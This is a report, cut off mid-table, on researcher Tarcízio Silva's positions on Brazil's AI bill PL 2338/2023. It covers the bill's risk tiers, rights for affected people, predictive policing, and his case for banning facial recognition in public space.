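# Tarcízio Silva's positions on Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 and its risk rules

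## Who is Tarcízio Silva, and what did the bill propose?

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, presented it in May 2023. The Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. As filed, the bill banned a few uses of AI, attached extra duties to a longer list of uses, and gave rights to anyone affected by an AI system's output. Tarcízio Silva, a researcher on technology and racism who lives in São Paulo, spoke at two Senate hearings on AI: in May 2022, before the bill was drafted, and in October 2023, while a committee was revising it. He supported the bill's design and wanted rules stricter than Europe's.

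### Silva's work and his idea of algorithmic racism

Silva had a business background before he worked on AI policy. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), the verbatim record of the October hearing, he tells the senators that he had used computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, in services for marketing, file management and mapping large databases. He said this experience had made him a great enthusiast of AI. He objects to particular uses of the technology, and he immediately went on to urge caution about using computer vision in criminal justice.

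According to the author's note to Oliveira and Silva (2023), in *Tecnologias Emergentes*, Silva has a master's degree in communication from the Federal University of Bahia and was then writing a doctoral thesis on antiracist regulation of AI at the Federal University of ABC. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has funded much of his public work. It first placed him as a fellow at Ação Educativa, a Brazilian human rights organisation, where he developed educational projects on technology and racism. The foundation's *Senior Fellow, Tech Policy* lists a second fellowship, from 2023 to 2025, for work on Brazilian AI policy.

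Mozilla also funded Desvelar, the project through which Silva collects research and keeps a public record of cases of algorithmic discrimination. *Desvelando la Discriminación Algorítmica* (2024) analysed 145 of those cases from 2010 to 2024. Records like this depend on people reporting harms, so they are good evidence of what can go wrong but don't reliably show how often it does.

Edições Sesc published Silva's book *Racismo algorítmico* in early 2022. According to Mozilla Foundation's *When AI Replicates Racial Discrimination* (2022), its six chapters cover social media, search engines, computer vision and facial recognition. *Racismo algorítmico, justiça epistêmica e reexistência digital*, an interview with Silva by academics, calls the book one of the first systematic critical studies of the subject in Brazil.

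In *Inteligência Artificial Responsável*, his slides for the October 2023 hearing, Silva repeats the book's full definition of algorithmic racism. It describes how, in a world shaped by white supremacy, technologies and people's ideas about what technology is for sort people by race. This sorting affects who gets status and resources and who suffers violence, to the disadvantage of minoritised groups. Silva treats this as a further layer on top of structural racism, the kind built into the ordinary working of institutions. The new layer makes the old exploitation harder to see.

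In an interview with Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, Silva said that algorithms intensify discriminatory practices that already exist. He said the point is not to imagine a system with a will of its own.

One example shows what the definition adds. *Inov(ação)*, an article on racial discrimination by algorithms, cites Silva's book for a case in which image-recognition systems mistook photographs of Black people holding thermometers for photographs of criminals holding guns. The mistake depended on the race of the person in the picture, whereas a purely technical error would occur no matter who held the thermometer. It also repeated an association between Black people and crime that is much older than the software. If a police force relied on such a system, its errors would also affect people who already face more suspicion than others. An engineer could reasonably treat the problem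 as a misclassification and look for better training pictures, which might correct the labels but would not reduce that suspicion.

### What he told the Commission of Jurists in 2022

In February 2022, Pacheco appointed the Commission of Jurists, a group of 18 legal experts, to draft a single text to replace three earlier AI bills then before the Senate. Silva spoke at one of its hearings on 12 May, as part of panel 7, on bias and discrimination. Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists the other speakers: Jamila Venturini of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, Denise Carvalho of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and the jurist Silvio Almeida.

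Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) contains his full speech. He began with the wording of the pending bills, one of which referred to the neutrality of technology. Silva thought neutrality was a mistaken aim, because people build technology in a particular society, with particular values. A law that recognises this, he argued, leaves room to debate which technology Brazil wants. He also doubted that principles could do much. He cited the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Josh Cowls, who found that most published principles for AI ethics restate those of bioethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy, and be just. Only explicability, the principle that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its results, was arguably new. Silva therefore asked for means of enforcement, and for an explicit commitment against racism and against discrimination on several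 grounds at once.

Silva turned next to education, which the pending bills treated largely as workforce training. He wanted schools to teach pupils about AI as citizens who may need to defend their rights against it. He cited a survey in which 113 Black technology specialists from across Brazil ranked their antiracist priorities. They put "epistemic racism" first, by which he meant that Black researchers, activists, managers and developers go unheard. He told the commission that its own membership was an example. He argued that Brazilians deny both that racism shapes their society and that technology has social effects, and that these two denials, which he called "double opacity", together make racism in technology very hard to discuss.

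Silva also asked for more time and a broader understanding of AI. The debate had focused on machine learning from huge datasets. Older symbolic systems, which follow rules written by experts, allow closer control, and newer research tries to combine the two approaches. Silva was interested in this partly because he was concerned about jobs. He feared AI built only to cut costs and jobs, whereas a therapy application built with psychologists' knowledge makes use of their profession.

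Finally, Silva argued that some technologies had already done enough harm to justify a ban or what he called a "reactive moratorium", and he named facial recognition and biometrics in public space. When the moderator, Danilo Doneda, asked the panel whether the law should forbid any uses outright, Silva explained the term. People usually defend a moratorium as a precaution against possible harm, but his would respond to harm that had already happened, whether through the new tools or the older practices they automate. He also named pricing based on a customer's emotional state and the tracking of workers to predict who will join a union, for which he cited Amazon.

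In the same answer, he described a problem that can arise even when the software works correctly. The press had reported that people had to provide their facial biometrics to receive a basic food basket. Brazilian data protection law gives weight to free and informed consent, and Silva asked how freely a hungry person can consent. This case is harder to explain for anyone who thinks of algorithmic racism as a problem of accuracy, though in his account the pressure comes from poverty, and the link to race depends on who is poor in Brazil.

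In a second round of questions, Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, asked how a law might combine risk-based and rights-based rules, since some hiring tools, for instance, do grave harm but nobody proposes to ban them. Another member, Bruno Bioni, asked Silva how legal drafting could address epistemic racism. The sound then failed, and the chair invited the speakers to reply in writing.

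### The bill as filed in May 2023

Pacheco (2023) gave a kind of answer to Keller's question in the bill itself, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. He based the bill on the commission's draft and described it as risk-based regulation combined with a rights-based model. By then, the commission had heard more than seventy experts and received 102 written submissions. In the explanatory statement attached to the bill, Pacheco rejected the idea of a trade-off between protecting fundamental rights and creating new economic value.

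The supplier, meaning whoever develops a system for the market or for its own service, classifies the system's risk. Under article 13, the supplier must make a preliminary assessment of every system before release and keep a record of it, even when it concludes that the system is not high-risk. Suppliers have a conflict of interest, because a high-risk label brings more documentation and testing (article 20), an algorithmic impact assessment (article 22), and liability for damage without proof of fault (article 27). As a check, the supervisory authority can reclassify a system, order an impact assessment, and punish a supplier for a false or incomplete classification.

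Excessive risk is the bill's term for prohibited uses. Article 14 has three:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety, or contrary to the law's foundations;
- the exploitation of a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to the same end;
- universal scoring of people by public authorities, on the basis of social behaviour or personality, to decide access to goods, services and public policies.

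The third ban leaves out private companies and applies only where the scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate". Article 15, in the same part of the bill, allows police to use remote biometric identification under certain conditions, but Silva wanted to ban this use.

High-risk uses are lawful but carry the extra duties. Article 17 lists fourteen purposes, including critical infrastructure, access to education, hiring and managing workers, eligibility for essential services, credit scoring, emergency response, the courts, health care, self-driving vehicles, biometric identification and border control. Three of the fourteen concern criminal investigation and policing, including systems that estimate a person's risk of offending. Under article 18, the authority can add to both the prohibited and high-risk lists after public consultation and a hearing.

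The bill met only some of the requests Silva had made the year before. He had wanted the monitoring of workers banned or suspended, but the bill classed it as a high-risk use. Emotion recognition as such appears only in article 7, which gives people exposed to it a right to be told. Pricing by emotional state is on neither the banned nor the high-risk list. The bill matched his view on neutrality. Its articles use the word "neutral" only after "apparently", in the passages on indirect discrimination. Article 4 defines indirect discrimination as a practice or criterion that looks neutral but puts a particular group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. Race, colour and ethnicity are among the protected characteristics. However, the word "racism" appears only in the bill's justification, in the name of the Inter-American Convention against Racism, from which Pacheco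 says the definitions come. It is impossible to tell how much of this came from Silva, because Almeida had also attacked neutrality on the same morning and had spent part of his time explaining indirect discrimination.

The rights in articles 5 to 12 apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Affected people can learn in advance that a system is automated and what it does. They can also ask for a free explanation of a particular decision within fifteen days, a deadline the organisation responsible may extend once. If a decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects their interests, they can contest it and ask for human review. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the operator must offer an effective alternative. A human must make the final decision when the outcome is hard to reverse or could endanger life or physical integrity (article 11). Article 12 bans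 systems that may lead to unlawful or abusive discrimination, direct or indirect. People can enforce these rights individually or collectively, before administrative bodies or in court (article 6).

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of a system's possible harms and the measures taken against them. The bill requires one for high-risk systems, in four steps: preparation, risk identification, mitigation, and monitoring. The assessors must be functionally independent, but they may work for the supplier unless the authority requires outsiders (article 23). Where harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The authority may require affected groups to take part in an assessment (article 24), whereas updates must include some public consultation, even if simplified (article 25). The conclusions are public, except for trade secrets.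 A public body that cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks its assessment finds must stop using the system (article 21).

Much therefore depends on the supervisory authority, which the bill does not name. Article 32 requires the executive branch to designate one. The authority would issue detailed rules, hear complaints, coordinate with sector regulators and impose penalties. The penalties include a warning, a fine of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infraction, and suspension of the AI system (article 36). The bill does not specify who would sit on the authority or how independent of the government it would be.

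### The stages in the Senate

Most of the debate on the filed text took place in the CTIA, the Senate's temporary internal committee on AI. In a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, Ana Luiza de Oliveira Gomes (2026) studied 14 of its hearings. Of the 104 people who took part in them, 89 were outside guests. Senator Eduardo Gomes was the committee's rapporteur, the legislator who writes the report and the revised text.

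- **17 February 2022:** Pacheco creates the Commission of Jurists.
- **12 May 2022:** Silva speaks on panel 7.
- **6 December 2022:** The commission delivers its final report and draft bill.
- **May 2023:** Pacheco presents PL 2338/2023.
- **16 August 2023:** The Senate's presidency refers the bill to the CTIA, according to the official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).
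- **31 October 2023:** Silva speaks at the CTIA's hearing on cybercrime and criminal justice.
- **24 April to 8 May 2024:** The rapporteur's office takes written contributions. More than 2,000 pages arrive, as ITS's *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) notes.
- **June 2024:** The rapporteur presents a substitute text, a full rewriting of the bill, as Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* reports.
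- **9 July 2024:** The CTIA postpones its vote.
- **5 December 2024:** The CTIA approves a revised substitute text. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the party groups had reached an agreement beforehand.
- **10 December 2024:** The full Senate approves the substitute text, which goes to the Chamber of Deputies.

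## How did he want the law to classify risk and protect the people affected?

At the CTIA's hearing on 31 October 2023, Silva argued that the harms already on record were enough for Congress to identify and ban certain uses of AI. He spoke for ten minutes by video link. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 13ª Reunião Semipresencial da CTIA* (2023) lists four other guests, from the European Commission, the Military Public Prosecutor's Office, the industry federation Fiesp and the Ministry of Justice.

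### From recorded harms to bans

He began by repeating his 2022 point that technology is not neutral. In the Senado Federal transcript *13ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he added that people can control technology, although this means negotiating between sectors, countries and ideologies. The second claim matters as much as the first because a law would be of little use if nobody could control the technology.

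Silva still held that principles alone are not enough. In his slides, he describes AI's part in deepening inequality as a political and economic matter before an ethical one. He told the senators that researchers and journalists had amply documented the harms. He pointed to his own Desvelar project and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. He said the database held more than 1,600 cases, ranging from the influence of generative AI to discriminatory pricing in delivery apps. Legislators can therefore start from known harms and identify the uses that cause them.

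Rony Vainzof, who spoke for Fiesp later that afternoon, repeated the figure of 1,600 and agreed that technology is not neutral, but he and Silva drew different conclusions. A record of harm shows that a use can go wrong, but not that a ban would work better than the testing, documentation and human review that the bill already required for high-risk systems. Silva's argument for a ban also needed a reason to think those safeguards would fail, and his comparison with Europe comes closest to giving one.

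### Why he wanted stricter rules than Europe's

Carlos Oliveira of the European Commission had spoken just before Silva. He explained that the European Union's AI Act, then still being negotiated, would treat AI in the administration of justice as high-risk. It would not allow decisions in justice and criminal investigation to rest on automated systems alone. Silva praised PL 2338/2023 for adapting the European approach and combining it with a defence of rights.

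Silva also argued that Brazilians need more protection than Europeans because Brazil has far higher rates of human rights violations and shows less respect for due process in criminal justice. He was answering an objection, which he had heard in the committee and elsewhere, that Brazil should not draw on European rules because it is more complex and has its own interests. He agreed that Brazil is different from Europe, but saw this as a reason for stronger protection. In his slides, he added poverty, inequality and police violence to the reasons, and mentioned Brazil's position in relation to foreign AI companies. He also asked for public investment alongside regulation, partly to defend the country's sovereignty.

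He didn't spell out how this supports bans in particular, but the reasoning is easy to infer. Human review and court authorisation depend on the officers and judges who carry them out. If those officials often disregard due process, these safeguards protect people less in Brazil than in a country where officials respect it. The argument applies best to policing and the courts, and much less to advertising or prices, where a weak criminal justice system is irrelevant. A police force that ignores safeguards may also ignore a ban, but it is easier to prove that a force used a forbidden tool than that it failed to reduce a risk enough.

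Silva also reminded the committee that Brazil had already committed itself to the 2010 Statute of Racial Equality and the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has constitutional status. He argued that these commitments oblige Brazil to guarantee equal opportunity and to research the causes and forms of racism, and said that it still lacked policies for studying the role of new digital technologies. The commitments give the state a reason to act but don't determine whether it should ban a use or regulate it.

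### The six groups of uses

In his speech, Silva named only facial recognition in public spaces because he was running out of time. His slides give the full list, which the table compares with the text Pacheco filed in May 2023.

| Use Silva wanted to prohibit | Place in the filed bill |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition and biometric identification in public space, at scale, or both | High risk; police may use it continuously in public under a specific federal law and a court order, in three kinds of case (articles 15 and 17) |
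| Emotion recognition, and reading character from the face or skull | On neither list as such; people exposed to emotion recognition must be told (article 7); police assessment of personality traits is high-risk (article 17) |
| Predictive policing and "hot spotting", meaning the targeting of places where crime seems likely | High risk (article 17) |
| Psychometric manipulation and behavioural models for marketing | Prohibited only where subliminal techniques or the exploitation of a vulnerable group lead people into harmful behaviour or conduct contrary to the law's foundations (article 14) |
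| Pricing and other discrimination in services according to emotional state | On neither list as such; the general ban on discriminatory systems might apply (article 12) |
| Tracking workers and predicting their behaviour | High risk (article 17) |

The filed bill prohibits none of the six groups outright. Silva's slides describe each in a single line, without definitions, and some of the lines are very broad. "Behavioural models for marketing" could cover most online advertising. Silva had used computer vision in marketing himself, so he probably didn't mean every such model, but a court would need more precise wording. The first line, on identification "at scale", is similarly unclear. It might cover a bank that checks its customers' faces, if "identification" includes confirming an identity that someone has already claimed.

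### A tool that forecasts where crime will occur

Suppose a state police force buys software that uses past crime reports and arrests, sorted by street and hour, to mark the blocks officers should patrol next week. Under the filed bill, the supplier would first have to classify the software's risk. Article 17's list of high-risk uses includes criminal investigation and public security, "in particular" for assessing the risk that an individual will offend. This software assesses places, not individuals, but "in particular" suggests that the clause covers other public security tools too. The software would probably count as high-risk, and the authority could reclassify it if the supplier had given it a lower rating.

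Before using the software, the force would have to hold a public consultation and a hearing, and disclose the data, the general logic and the test results (article 21). The data would have to represent the people affected and be tested for discriminatory bias. The force would have to log who used the tool and why. The software would also need an algorithmic impact assessment, which could oblige the force to stop using it. If the force met all these requirements, the patrols could go ahead, but Silva's scheme would not allow them even then.

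The best reason for his view is that arrest records reflect where police have looked as well as where people have committed crimes. If a force has patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily, the software may send officers back there, the extra patrols will lead to more arrests, and the next forecast, which uses those arrests, will seem to confirm the first. A test for bias may miss this because the police rarely have an independent record of all crime to compare with their own. The problem is smaller for crimes such as car theft, which owners report regardless of where police patrol. A tool that used only reports of stolen cars would be easier to defend, but Silva makes no exception for one in his slides.

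In his slides, Silva refers to a technical note instead of making the argument himself. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), of the policy institute LAPIN, wrote the note, and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede published it in August 2023. Silva belonged to the coalition and recommended the note twice at the hearing. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira argue that predictive policing relies on opaque, racist and inconsistent data and has no proven benefit for public safety, and that putting it on the high-risk list amounts to approving it. They also cite a European Parliament vote of 11 May 2023 in favour of a ban, so the demand for a ban was closer to European opinion than the contrast with Europe might suggest.

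Most of the note's evidence concerns tools that judge people, such as COMPAS, an American system that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found it to be biased against Black people. Azevedo and colleagues also focus on people in their proposed wording, which would prohibit individual risk assessments and the "analytical study of crimes relating to natural persons". Silva's mention of hot spotting more clearly covers forecasts about places. The coalition's phrase about "analytical study" is also too broad, because in the bill it describes searching large datasets for hidden patterns, which investigators might also do to trace money laundering.

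Roberta Pimentel, who headed data protection at the Military Public Prosecutor's Office, defended the high-risk clauses at the same hearing. She said that criminals would build AI without obeying any regulation, so investigators needed effective tools. But she thought predictive policing needed more discussion, and suggested a working group with a deadline. Her examples, fraud and cyberattacks, are a fair case for letting investigators analyse digital evidence but do little to justify forecasts for street patrols.

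### Information, justification and a share in decisions

The policing example also shows a gap in the bill's rights. If software sends officers to a street and they stop someone there, the software has not produced a decision about that person, who may never learn that it exists. In his slides, Silva asks for better information rights for affected people but gives no detail. Azevedo and colleagues point out that under article 7, people have a right to information before they contract or use a system. This could leave out people whom others subject to a system, such as passers-by in front of a camera or customers whose credit a bank is scoring. They propose extending the right to anyone who interacts with a system or whose personal data it processes. This would cover the passer-by but might still exclude the person on the patrolled street, if the forecast uses only data about places.

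Silva also writes that high-risk and large-scale systems should require proof before deployment that they don't infringe rights and that their operators can control any damage. The filed bill already requires technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market, and the authority must receive the impact assessment, but release doesn't depend on anyone accepting the assessment. Scale counts only as one of the criteria by which the authority may later add to the lists (article 18). Silva's slides don't say whether a system must be both high-risk and large-scale to fall under his rule. They also don't say who would judge the proof, and the rule would change little if the operator did.

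He also wanted impact assessments to give the public a say and to examine the system's purpose and context, the practices of the sector, and the groups affected, as well as the model with its inputs and outputs. For public bodies, he relied on a United Nations report by Tendayi Achiume, then special rapporteur on racism. She recommended that authorities assess effects on human rights and racial equality before adopting such systems, and that representatives of marginalised racial and ethnic groups help design and carry out the assessments. The bill's consultation before public use only partly meets this recommendation, because a police force can consult residents and then ignore them. Helping to design the assessment would let residents decide which questions it covers.

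Silva applied the same idea to the supervisor. He wanted groups representing vulnerable populations to take part in its decisions, together with academics, organised civil society and trade unions. He also wanted it to have functional, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy. In his slides, he doesn't mention a seat for companies, which an industry federation would surely ask for, or explain how to choose who speaks for a vulnerable group. Azevedo and colleagues ask for the same four kinds of autonomy but are more practical about the institution. They would give its directors security of tenure and accept the existing data protection authority as the supervisor if it received wider powers, more money and more expert staff.

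Silva made two further requests about how AI systems are made. He wanted the debate to advance on how to measure energy use and other environmental effects. The filed bill makes environmental protection one of its foundations and requires companies to report incidents that seriously damage the environment, but it doesn't require them to report consumption routinely. Azevedo and colleagues drafted an article requiring developers and operators to document energy and water use. They cite a planned Google data centre in Uruguay that could use 7.6 million litres of water a day in summer, as much drinking water as 55,000 people use. Silva also asked for transparency about the workers who train AI, help model it and produce content for it. The bill's high-risk list protects workers managed by an AI system, but not the people who label its training data.

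In his closing remarks, Silva answered a question about how companies collect training data. He recommended datasheets for datasets, a method devised by Timnit Gebru (then at Google), Kate Crawford (Microsoft) and several colleagues. Whoever builds a dataset answers a list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, how secure it is and who holds the copyright. Silva thought the answers would help a supervisor question developers, and that having to answer would make developers more careful. He admitted that the work is expensive but thought it worthwhile even where no law requires it, which left more room for voluntary practice than his list of bans did. Documentation doesn't remove bias from the data, since even perfectly documented arrest records still reflect where the police chose to patrol.

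### What he added in 2024

*Artificial Intelligence and Racial Discrimination in Brazil* (Silva and Silva, 2024) collects contributions from twelve people for a report by the UN special rapporteur on racism. Fernanda dos Santos Rodrigues Silva and Tarcízio Silva organised the collection, and the institute IRIS published it. Tarcízio Silva co-wrote only the introduction, with Fernanda Silva, and a short chapter on the "diversity crisis" in technology, with Taís Oliveira. Horrara Moreira wrote the criticism of the bill's article 15, and Pedro Monteiro wrote the chapter on facial recognition, so neither is direct evidence of Tarcízio Silva's views.

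The two parts he co-wrote give a fuller reason for including affected groups in the supervisory body, but don't revise his list of bans. Oliveira and Silva cite a survey in which 32.7% of companies had no Black people on their technology teams, while in 68.5% of cases Black people made up at most a tenth of the team. They argue that such teams plan technology from too few points of view and foresee fewer of its harms, and that the absence of Black people also distorts the rules meant to govern it. According to the introduction, the Commission of Jurists had no Black member.

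The figures are good evidence of exclusion, but they don't show whether more diverse teams build less discriminatory systems. Such teams could plausibly foresee more harms, since people who have experienced a problem are more likely to look for it. Diversity is less likely to help where a company already knows about the harm and profits from it. The filed bill already required inclusive design teams for high-risk systems (article 20), but it had no equivalent rule for the supervisor.

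### Should the law contain a fixed list?

Vainzof accepted risk-based regulation but didn't want the law to fix the risks in a closed list. In the Senado Federal's transcript, he says the sector using AI should assess the risk according to legal criteria. He said that many uses in health care may be high-risk while others are not, and that perhaps only people in health care can refine the distinction. He wanted flexible rules and sectoral codes of conduct that an authority could endorse.

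Silva's argument from recorded harms is convincing where the record is strong. Congress doesn't need to wait for a sector's opinion about a use that has repeatedly injured people, and those people usually have no voice in the sector's assessment. Policing is the clearest case, because there the "sector that uses AI" is the police. Vainzof's argument is stronger for new uses, because a record of past harm can't be used to classify a system that nobody has tried. He recalled that generative AI had forced European legislators to reopen their discussions. The filed bill already offers a compromise. It lets the authority extend both lists, and one criterion is that a similar system has caused damage before, which is very close to Silva's method. Sectors can also write codes of practice, which the authority can approve. The remaining dispute is over who should make the final decision.

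Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, objected that the bill treated whole sectors such as health and education as high-risk, when the risk lies in particular activities. He said an AI system that helps a doctor diagnose breast cancer lowers the risk, whereas one that performs surgery raises it. He was right about health, since article 17 covers health applications in general and expressly includes aids to diagnosis, but most of the article's list describes purposes such as credit scoring or screening job applicants rather than whole sectors.

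Silva's six groups are also uses, so the objection hardly applies to his bans. His request that assessments consider context and purpose is even in line with Pontes's examples. They disagree about whose risk to count. A diagnostic tool can help most patients but work less well for a group poorly represented in its training data, and Azevedo and colleagues mention research that found racial bias in systems used by health plans. Hospitals could still use the breast cancer tool if it were labelled high-risk, but someone would have to check how well it works for different patients. Pontes could reasonably call the cost of that check excessive for the simplest health applications.

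Marcela Mattiuzzo had raised a different problem five days earlier, on behalf of Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade. Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) records her complaint that the bill gives affected people the same rights whatever the system's risk, with no guidance on adapting those rights to it. She was partly right. The rights to information and explanation have no threshold, so a person could in principle demand an explanation of a song recommendation. But the rights to contest a decision and to ask for human review apply only to decisions of some consequence, so they depend on the effect on the person rather than the system's risk category.

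Silva praised the combination of risks and rights but did not address this drawback. He could have replied that the supplier makes the first classification, so if rights depended on it, a supplier that wrongly called its system low-risk would also deprive people of the means to discover the mistake. Mattiuzzo's account of discrimination supports this. She explained that a system may act on a chance correlation that no one would think to look for, such as the one between swimming-pool drownings and the number of films featuring Nicolas Cage, which rose and fell together for a decade. A right to an explanation might reveal such a pattern, which Silva's catalogue of known harms would miss. Mattiuzzo's demand for guidance still stands, but the coalition partly met it by asking in its note for information that is "proportionate" as well as sufficient. A song recommendation might then need only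 a line of text, while a refused loan might need a full account of the reasons.

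## Why did he want facial recognition in public space banned?

Silva accepted many uses of computer vision but urged caution about its use in criminal justice, especially facial recognition. In October 2023 he asked for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric identification used in public space, at scale, or both.

Facial recognition software on a street camera finds each face in the picture, turns it into a string of numbers, and compares these with the numbers for every face on a watch list. If two sets are similar enough, an officer gets an alert. The police set the threshold for a match, and a lower threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false alerts. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares a face only with the one its owner chose to store, but a street system has to process everyone who passes, because it can only find a listed face by checking every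 face.

### Unequal errors and everyone's rights

Silva's material contains two reasons for a ban. One is that the software makes more mistakes about Black people. The other is that scanning a public place weakens the rights of everyone there, even if the software makes no mistake about them. In the Senado Federal transcript, he gives only the second reason, saying that the technology can erode the whole population's rights in several ways. The first comes from his work on algorithmic racism and the reading list at the end of his slides.

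That list includes *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The results show that a product can look accurate on average and still fail one group badly, though they don't measure the error rate of a police system, which matches faces to a watch list instead of guessing gender.

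More accurate software could resolve much of this first complaint. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a metro station in a day, 20 of them wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. The police would get about 100 false alerts and at most 20 correct ones, so at least five in six alerts would be wrong. If engineers cut that error rate to one in 100,000 for people of every race, the police would get about one false alert a day.

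More accurate cameras would still check almost 100,000 people whom nobody suspects of anything. On the second ground for a ban, greater accuracy can make things worse, because with a different watch list the same network could follow a union organiser or a journalist more reliably than before.

Accurate facial recognition would not remove all the racial inequality either. If a city puts most of its cameras in Black neighbourhoods, or fills its watch list from records that reflect unequal policing, Black residents will face more stops even when error rates are equal across racial groups.

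### The London trials and the Brazilian record

Silva cited two studies, one British and one Brazilian, to support his request for a ban. The British study is a 2019 independent report by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex on the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. The researchers observed the last six of the ten trials, between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat in the control rooms, joined officers on the street, and attended briefings.

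The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Police operators rejected 16 as not credible and sent officers after the people in the other 26. Four disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the remaining 22. Identity checks showed that the software had misidentified 14 of them and correctly identified eight.

The Metropolitan Police preferred to divide the false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand. Both calculations can be correct, as the metro example shows. The police figure is a passer-by's risk of a false alert, but the researchers' figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone in the street, because it shows how far to trust an alert.

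Fussey and Murray also found problems that better matching would not solve. Some entries on the watch lists were out of date, so officers stopped people for matters the courts had already dealt with. No British law explicitly authorised the trials, and the researchers thought it highly possible that a court would find them unlawful. The study therefore strongly supports Silva's concern about rights, but only weakly supports the racial ground, because 42 matches are far too few to compare error rates between groups.

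The Brazilian study came from O Panóptico, a project that monitors police use of facial recognition, and examined how the state of Goiás influenced the technology's spread through the country. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) describes research on Goiás which found that newly opened companies with no evident expertise had won contracts worth millions, usually without competitive bidding. This evidence is more about procurement than about race or privacy, but it matters to Silva's case because a government that doesn't check its supplier's competence is unlikely to check the supplier's error rates.

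Later findings suggest that the problem has grown. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates CESeC, the research centre behind O Panóptico, presented slides titled *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas* to the Chamber of Deputies' AI committee in September 2025. He counted 442 facial recognition projects in Brazil, which could put 87 million people under surveillance, about two-fifths of the population. He told the deputies that studies from 2025 still found racial bias despite technical progress.

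In May 2025, CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office published a joint study. According to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition involved a misidentification, which is close to the London result of 14 in 22. The study also reported that error rates differ by race. But it urgently recommended a specific national law, standard procedures that respect due process, and regular independent audits. People can accept most of Silva's evidence and still prefer strict regulation to a ban.

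### The case for police use

Carlos Eduardo Sobral, head of intelligence at the Ministry of Justice's public security secretariat, gave the fullest defence of police AI at the October 2023 hearing. He had run the Federal Police's cybercrime unit for eight years. Like Roberta Pimentel of the military prosecution service, he expected criminals to use AI regardless of Brazilian law, since they could develop their tools abroad. He argued that the state therefore needed the same technology, under strict control, with audits and a traceable record of every use. He added that a person always evaluates the result and makes the decision.

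Sobral's best examples were about searching images. Investigators use software to filter millions of pictures for signs of child sexual abuse, spot criminal symbols, and work out where a photograph was taken. These are strong arguments for police AI, but none involves scanning people in the street, so a ban limited to public space would not affect them. Silva's phrase "at scale", however, might cover a search for one victim's face across millions of seized files. Sobral acknowledged that facial recognition itself did not yet have a long record of usefulness, though he said it was on the agenda and its limits were a matter for public debate.

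Pimentel was more worried about the drawbacks of restrictions. She said developers agree that more accurate AI tends to be harder to explain, so lawmakers have to weigh accuracy against transparency. She also said that developers need large datasets and that data protection should not become an obstacle to AI. The trade-off she described is a problem for Sobral's safeguards, though neither of them mentioned it. If the most accurate systems are the hardest to explain, an auditor will find it harder to establish why a system keeps flagging the wrong people.

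Audits can still be quite useful. An auditor can count false alerts by race without understanding the software's inner workings, and can use a log of searches to catch an officer who looks up a former partner. Human review helps too, but in London officers stopped the wrong people even after operators had screened the alerts. The stop has already harmed an innocent person by the time an officer checks their documents.

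A court order can limit whom the police put on a watch list, but the cameras must still scan everyone else to find those people. Judicial control therefore does not answer most of Silva's second objection.

An outright ban is hardest to defend when a child has been kidnapped, police have a photograph, and a judge allows them to search the cameras at one bus terminal for six hours. Many people would accept being scanned for that purpose. Silva did not discuss such a case at the hearing, but one could reply, based on his argument about Brazil's weak respect for due process, that a city has to install the network before the kidnapping and officials will then find other uses for it. This reply is more persuasive where police have a record of ignoring limits than where courts enforce them. Direct evidence that the cameras deter people from protesting or meeting would strengthen it, but neither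 Silva's speech nor the Essex figures provide any.

### How the biometric article changed

The bill's rule on remote biometric identification changed between 2023 and 2024. The table shows the version Pacheco filed, the preliminary substitute text that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, released on 24 April 2024, and the text the Senate approved that December.

| | May 2023 (article 15) | April 2024 (article 14) | December 2024 (article 13, item VII) |
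|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Police may use continuous identification in public only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it in an individual criminal case | Ban on real-time identification in public, with four exceptions | Ban on real-time identification in public, as an excessive risk, with four exceptions |
| Criminal investigations | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years | Any but minor offences, if a judge approves beforehand, there are reasonable signs of the person's involvement, and no other means of proof is available | As in April 2024 |
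| Victims and missing people | Searches for crime victims or missing people | The same, plus serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety | As in April 2024 |
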